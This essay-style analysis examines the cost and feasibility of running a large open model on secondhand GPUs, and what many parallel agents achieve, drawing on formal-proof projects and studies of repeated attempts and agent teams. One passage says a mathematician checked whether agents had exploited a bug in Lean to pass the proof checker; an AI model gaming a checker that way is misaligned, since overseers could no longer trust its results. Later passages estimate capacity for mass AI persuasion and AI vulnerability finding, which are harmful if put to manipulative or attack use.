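**Heavier compression** is the easiest option, because other people have often done the work already. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores K3's experts at 2.5 bits per weight, which lets the model fit on one server of eight H200s with room for about 700,000 tokens of text. It would still need two servers of A100s or H100s, because fitting K3 into a single 640 GB server would mean shrinking the experts to about 1.5 bits, with no room left for the cache. Moonshot trained the model to tolerate 4 bits, not 2.5, so a user would need to test whether the smaller version still does the job. The smaller version would run only about 8% faster for one user, because most of the data read for each token comes from the uncompressed layers.

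**A server's main memory** is much larger than a GPU's but slower. Two A100s could hold the 111 GB of weights that every token uses, and main memory could hold the experts. Sending the chosen experts to a GPU over a typical 32 GB-per-second connection would take 0.8 seconds per token. It is faster for the server's CPUs to do the experts' arithmetic. If they can read 400 GB per second, their part takes about 65 milliseconds and the GPUs' part about 27, which limits the speed to 11 tokens per second.

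That is good enough for one patient user, but extra users would slow it down badly. A batch of 64 would use about 990 GB of experts, which would take 2.5 seconds to read at that speed. The total would be about 26 tokens per second, or one every 2.5 seconds for each user. Apple's computers avoid the split because the processor and graphics chip share one large memory, which is how Hannun could run a trillion-parameter model on two desktop machines.

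**Splitting the model over several servers** keeps all the weights in fast memory. Each token passes from one group of layers to the next as a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. K3's layers can also draw on the output of much earlier layers, which adds somewhat to the traffic. Even at 2,800 tokens per second, a server would send only about 40 MB per second to the next, which a cheap office network can carry. But a prompt of 100,000 tokens requires sending about 1.4 GB between them, which takes about a second at 10 gigabits per second and over three minutes on a typical home upload. The three A100 servers therefore don't need the expensive network they had in their original cluster, as long as they are in the same building.

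**Volunteer networks** split a model over the internet in the same way. Petals, which researchers launched in 2022, let people with gaming cards each hold a few layers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM generated about one token per second this way, because each token had to pass through every participant's computer in turn. K3.1 Pro would fill at least 65 cards with 24 GB each, so if every step took 50 milliseconds, a single token would take more than three seconds. Three volunteers, each with a server of A100s, could manage about six tokens per second. Participants can also inspect the data that passes through their machines, so these networks are unsuitable for confidential work.

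The owner of a single server would usually do better with a smaller model, such as GLM-5.3. Its 8-bit version takes up about 743 GB, according to the GPU rental company Spheron, and fits on eight H200s. At 4 bits, it would fit on eight A100s with more than 250 GB to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports that Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.3 level with the original Kimi K3 in August, so the server's owner would give up only the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

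### The price a secondhand machine has to beat

People can use K3.1 Pro without owning the hardware to run it. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). A million of each costs $12, compared with $0.75 for the latest small models from DeepSeek and MiniMax at off-peak times.

Suppose someone gets 24 A100s for free. Each draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and data-centre space costs an illustrative $150 a month per kilowatt, each GPU costs about $0.29 an hour to run, and all 24 cost about $6.80 an hour.

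If only one person uses the machine, a million output tokens cost about $16 even at the theoretical top speed, which is more than Moonshot charges. With 192 users, the cost falls to $0.67 at top speed, or about $2 at a third of that speed. To beat Moonshot's price, the users would also have to keep the machine busy, because it costs about $164 a day to run. That would buy 16 million output tokens from Moonshot, roughly what three AI agents would produce writing 60 tokens per second each around the clock.

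At $1.60 an hour each, November's posted median for chips of that age, the same 24 GPUs would cost about $11 per million tokens with 192 users at a third of top speed, which is no cheaper than Moonshot's service. At $0.20 an hour, they would cost about $1.40. A glut could therefore make it worthwhile for a medium-sized organisation to run its own copy, though someone with occasional questions would still do better to pay by the token. Even today, confidentiality might justify the extra cost for some owners.

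### Can a free A100 lose to a new chip?

Cao and colleagues found that V100s cost more per token than H100s, even though V100s are almost worthless secondhand, so a chip can be too expensive to run even if it is free. The A100 is harder to rule out because, per watt of rated power, it reads memory about 70% faster than a V100 and slightly faster than an H100.

New chips are also getting cheaper to run. InferenceX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, replays real sessions of AI coding agents on different chips and compares the output per dollar of total cost, including the hardware. In November, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reported that, at every response speed, Amazon's Trainium3 beat every other chip tested, including the GB300, except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. Secondhand GPUs would have to compete with Trainium3 as well as newer Nvidia GPUs.

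InferenceX concentrates on current hardware, but a rough calculation can compare a free A100 with a new B300. The B300 costs $68,035 per GPU at the asking price for a new server, spread here over four years without interest. The B300 draws about 2 kilowatts.

| Cost per hour | Free A100 | New B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server | $0 | $1.94 |
| Electricity | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| Space | $0.21 | $0.41 |
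| Total | $0.29 | $2.51 |
| For the memory bandwidth of one A100 | $0.29 | $0.64 |
| For the arithmetic of one A100 | $0.29 | $0.17 |

The free A100 is the better choice when memory speed is the limit, as when a model generates text for a moderate number of users, but the worse one when arithmetic is the limit, as when a model processes long prompts. Coding agents process far more text than they generate, so an operator who serves them would have less use for free A100s than one whose users want long answers to short questions.

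A bust would also make the B300 cheaper. If its price fell by 72%, to about $19,000, it would match the free A100 at writing and beat it by a wide margin at reading. B300s could well sell for that price in a market where A100s are free. An operator with a limited power supply would prefer the B300 even before its price fell that far, because a megawatt of B300s reads memory about twice as fast as a megawatt of A100s and does about seven times as much arithmetic.

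Free A100s are most attractive to owners who already have the space. Without rent, an A100 costs $0.08 an hour to run, while a free B300 in a rented data centre would cost about $0.15 an hour for the same memory bandwidth. A university with an underused machine room and 24 kilowatts of spare power could run K3.1 Pro on free A100s for a few dozen researchers, spending about $46 a day on electricity.

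## Many copies at once: what large-scale inference adds to a fixed model

The owner of a whole cluster could run dozens of copies of K3.1 Pro, each serving many AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal for hours or days. Extra copies don't change the weights, so no single agent gets better, but together the agents can try a problem many times, divide up a large job or produce more output. The best-documented examples are two mathematical projects from 2026.

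### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had £1 million and five years to formalize this proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized it in 11 days.

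The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of all the statements and of which ones depend on which. Work on each statement usually went like this:

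1. An agent wrote the statement in Lean and added it to the graph.
2. Other agents checked that it was true as written.
3. An agent proved it, either directly or by splitting it into smaller statements and assuming those.
4. Lean checked the proof.

Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so many agents could work without editing the same text. Descriptions in ordinary language helped them find and reuse earlier results.

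The second step matters because an agent can waste days trying to prove something false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last day after arguing that a particular case worked. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. The agents were worse at judging difficulty, and expected one step to take weeks when it took two hours and sixteen minutes.

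People wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Because Prove2Me checks statements one at a time, a final check recompiled the whole proof and looked for circular arguments. Buzzard also compiled it himself, searched for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean, and concluded that this was extremely unlikely.

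The proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, using an internal model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web calculated that this text would have cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens. That figure excludes the tokens the agents read, and Anthropic pays less than list price to run its own models.

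### A thousand agents in 29 hours

Anthropic later repeated the project with far more agents and a newer model. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers with no Prove2Me and no researcher directing them. They shared their work through a database and Git, an ordinary tool for managing code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the list price behind the last figure in the table:

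| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Output at list price | $300,000 | About $80,000 |

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra agents. The second team had a better model, and it started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and a list of 59 intermediate milestones, so it already knew a workable route. Its work does show that general-purpose tools can keep 1,000 agents productive on one job.

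The agents also needed a lot of ordinary computing resources. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own small virtual machine. A buyer of secondhand GPUs would need to supply these virtual machines too.

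### The classification of finite simple groups

The startup Axiom Math took on a much longer proof. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

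People contributed more to this project than to Anthropic's. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. According to Huxiu, the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

Lean's checks exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints, but 34 needed real attention. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Axiom's system found a counterexample to a key claim. A new theorem, developed with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon, filled the gap. The project produced a little new mathematics, although nearly all of the work was translation.

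Smaller budgets can also produce substantial mathematical results. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, recounts how a self-described "math noob" spent a month of free time and many tokens to prove a conjecture that had been open for 50 years. Chen, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, hope to combine the token budgets of many such people on large projects.

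### Trying again and again

The simplest use of extra copies is to give them all the same problem. For *k* independent attempts with a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | Almost 100% | About 3,000 |
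| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave an open-weight model from DeepSeek a set of real software faults to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system managed 43%. Open models are much stronger now, but they still solve more problems when given more attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open-weight theorem prover from 2025, solved 82.4% of a set of competition problems in Lean with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192, which is 256 times as many.

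Progress slows like this because the formula describes a single problem, while a test contains many of varying difficulty. Suppose a model gets 10% of its attempts right. If every problem has a 10% success rate, 100 attempts at each will solve practically all of them. If the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, 100 attempts at each will solve no more problems than one attempt would. Most tests fall in between. Repeated attempts quickly solve the moderately hard problems, leaving those on which the success rate is tiny or zero.

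Copies of one model also tend to fail together because they learned the same facts and the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a question, most of the others probably will too, so 1,000 attempts may be worth only a few independent ones. An owner can reduce this by mixing different models or giving each copy a different approach. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents can also add up to a failure of the whole system when the agents interact.

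Someone or something then has to pick out the right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker would accept about one correct answer and 100 wrong ones. For an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong, the checker has to accept fewer than one bad answer in 10,000. Lean can do that, and so can a good set of tests for some software. Without such a checker, people often choose the most common answer or use another model as a judge. Brown and colleagues found that these methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept turning up among the rejected ones.

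### Working as a team

Independent copies repeat each other's mistakes and can't use each other's discoveries. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share notes through a common folder in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a team that shared notes solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could.

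The same held for two research-style problems. In one, four agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the smallest program they could that recognizes handwritten digits. Working together, they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. But independent agents could do better when compute was limited or progress was hard to measure. If agents can't tell which idea is working, sharing may lead them all to pursue the same bad one.

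Agent teams have a weaker record in software. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a test of building software, and the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. The difference in score was statistically significant for only one of the four combinations of model and effort level, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Having one agent think for longer was often a reasonable alternative.

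A job's structure limits how much a team can speed it up. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* agents can finish at most this many times faster than one:

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 100 agents can be at most about 17 times faster than one agent, and 1,000 agents about 20 times faster. Formal proofs suit large teams because an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Even so, two of the deepest parts of the Fermat proof were not finished until its final minute.

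Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly add speed. He reads the experiments as showing that the ability to solve harder problems rises very little after the first few agents, and may stop rising altogether. He also notes that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The introduction to his essay mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, but we can't tell from that success how a smaller team would have done. Park and colleagues provide better evidence against him because they directly compared teams with independent agents, though with far fewer than a thousand agents at a time.

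### How many agents 1,000 GPUs could run

The earlier figures for K3.1 Pro give a rough estimate for a lot of 1,000 H100s. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model's files take up 1,557 GB, so three servers of eight GPUs hold one copy. The lot holds 41 copies, with 16 GPUs to spare.
- Each copy works on three batches of agents at once, one per server.
- The GPUs generate text at a third of the limit that their memory bandwidth sets. The rest of the time goes to exchanging data, reading prompts and waiting.
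- Each copy has 360 GB left for the agents' text, at 28 kilobytes per token plus about 0.3 GB per agent.
- Every agent writes continuously.

| Agents per batch | Agents at once | Text each agent can keep in memory | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 984 | About 500,000 tokens | 29 | 29,000 |
| 16 | 1,968 | About 250,000 tokens | 19 | 37,000 |
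| 64 | 7,872 | About 50,000 tokens | 8 | 64,000 |

The lot could therefore run between 1,000 and 8,000 agents, depending on how fast they must be and how much text they must keep in context. The agents in the second Fermat run averaged about 19 tokens per second each, including time spent waiting for Lean. At that pace, the lot could run about 2,000. It could run more if the agents often paused for tools, and fewer if they read much more than they wrote. If they read ten new tokens for each one they wrote, reading would use about a fifth of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity in the middle case.

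Together, these GPUs would take about 15 hours to write the 2 billion tokens of the second Fermat run. That would cost $30,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and $3,000 at $0.20, compared with $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price. K3.1 Pro might need many more tokens than Claude to finish the same proof, or might fail. But its successors will probably catch up, since open models have lagged by only a short time so far.

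The servers also wouldn't have to be in one place. The copies don't exchange data and the agents' shared notes are only text, so 41 owners with three servers each could run the same team from 41 buildings.

A thousand GPUs are still a tiny part of the world's capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. At that rate, the thousand GPUs' share would halve every five and a half months. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and a bust would presumably slow it further.

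### Which jobs gain most

**Formal proof** gains the most, because it divides into thousands of pieces and has a nearly perfect checker. The evidence for this gain is also the strongest. The limit now is people's time to read the results. The Next Web reports that Mathlib had around 3,000 proposed additions waiting and that its reviewers were reluctant to look at code written by AI. None of the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof can enter the library in their present form.

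**Searching code for flaws** has a similar structure. Agents can examine thousands of files separately, and a program that makes the software crash proves a flaw is real. In 2025, systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In July 2026, Claude found weaknesses that expert reviewers had missed in two cryptographic algorithms. These results show that AI can find flaws, but they don't measure how many more it finds with more copies. Subtle flaws that cause no crash are also much harder to confirm.

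**Building software** benefits less reliably. Tests catch many mistakes, which is why repeated attempts helped so much in Brown and colleagues' study, but they rarely cover everything a customer wants. The parts of a program also have to fit together, and Vals AI's results suggest that coordinating them can cancel most of the benefit of using a team. A company with many small, separate faults to fix would gain more than one designing a single new product.

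**Synthetic data**, meaning training examples written by a model, is easy to produce in any quantity, but more of it is useful only if it is good and varied. The results from s1 and from the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs support combining cheap inference with a good filter, but few published experiments vary the amount of data while keeping everything else fixed.

**Mass persuasion** has the largest gap between output and effect. If the model writes 1,500 tokens per conversation, the lot in the middle row of the table could hold about 2 million conversations a day. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that short conversations could shift political opinions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.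 But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find millions of people willing to talk to a machine, get past the platforms' defences and compete with everyone else who had cheap GPUs. There is very little evidence on how much of the effect would remain under those conditions.

### Who gains from inference scaling

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that model weights would matter less if AI progress came to depend on using more compute for each task. People could still download an open model or steal a closed one, but they would need a lot of chips to get its best results. Laws that single out models by their training compute would also miss abilities that appear only when a model is run with a lot of compute. And because inference can be spread over many sites, the most capable systems would depend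 less on huge, conspicuous data centres.

A glut would partly reverse Ord's first conclusion. If a lack of chips keeps people from using an open model fully, a 90% fall in chip prices makes the free weights worth more. Two other developments also weaken that conclusion. Newer models need fewer tokens for the same job, as the second Fermat run did. Developers can also train a model on its predecessor's successful attempts, so that it needs only a few attempts at something that once took 1,000. Ord thinks this could speed up AI progress inside the leading companies. For open models, it means that an ability that is expensive to use now may later be available cheaply in a model anyone can download.

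Lennart Heim, who considered fears about decentralized training overstated, looks at the total compute each actor has. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), he, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown argued that cheaper computing gives more people access to a given ability, while the richest developers use the same savings to reach new abilities first. Heim applied similar reasoning to countries in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), arguing that even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run more of them, for more users and on harder tasks.

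The formula for repeated attempts helps show where such an advantage matters. Colossus 2 has about 1,500 times the computing power of the lot of 1,000 H100s. Suppose the lot can make 10,000 attempts at a problem and Colossus 2 can make 15 million. Both would almost certainly solve a problem with a success rate of 1% per attempt. If the rate were one in a million, the lot would have a 1% chance and Colossus 2 would almost certainly succeed. The larger owner's advantage is therefore in problems that the model can barely solve and a machine can check. If Naam is right that extra agents soon stop helping, few such problems exist, and a lot of 1,000 GPUs can get most of what a given model can do.

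Heim's argument is strongest where actors compete over quantity, such as how many customers they serve or experiments they run, and weaker for harms that require only one success. An attacker who needs a single flaw in a hospital's software doesn't need more computing power than a large company. The company may find and repair the flaw first if it uses its greater computing power on defence, but the repair still has to reach the hospital, which can take much longer than finding the flaw.
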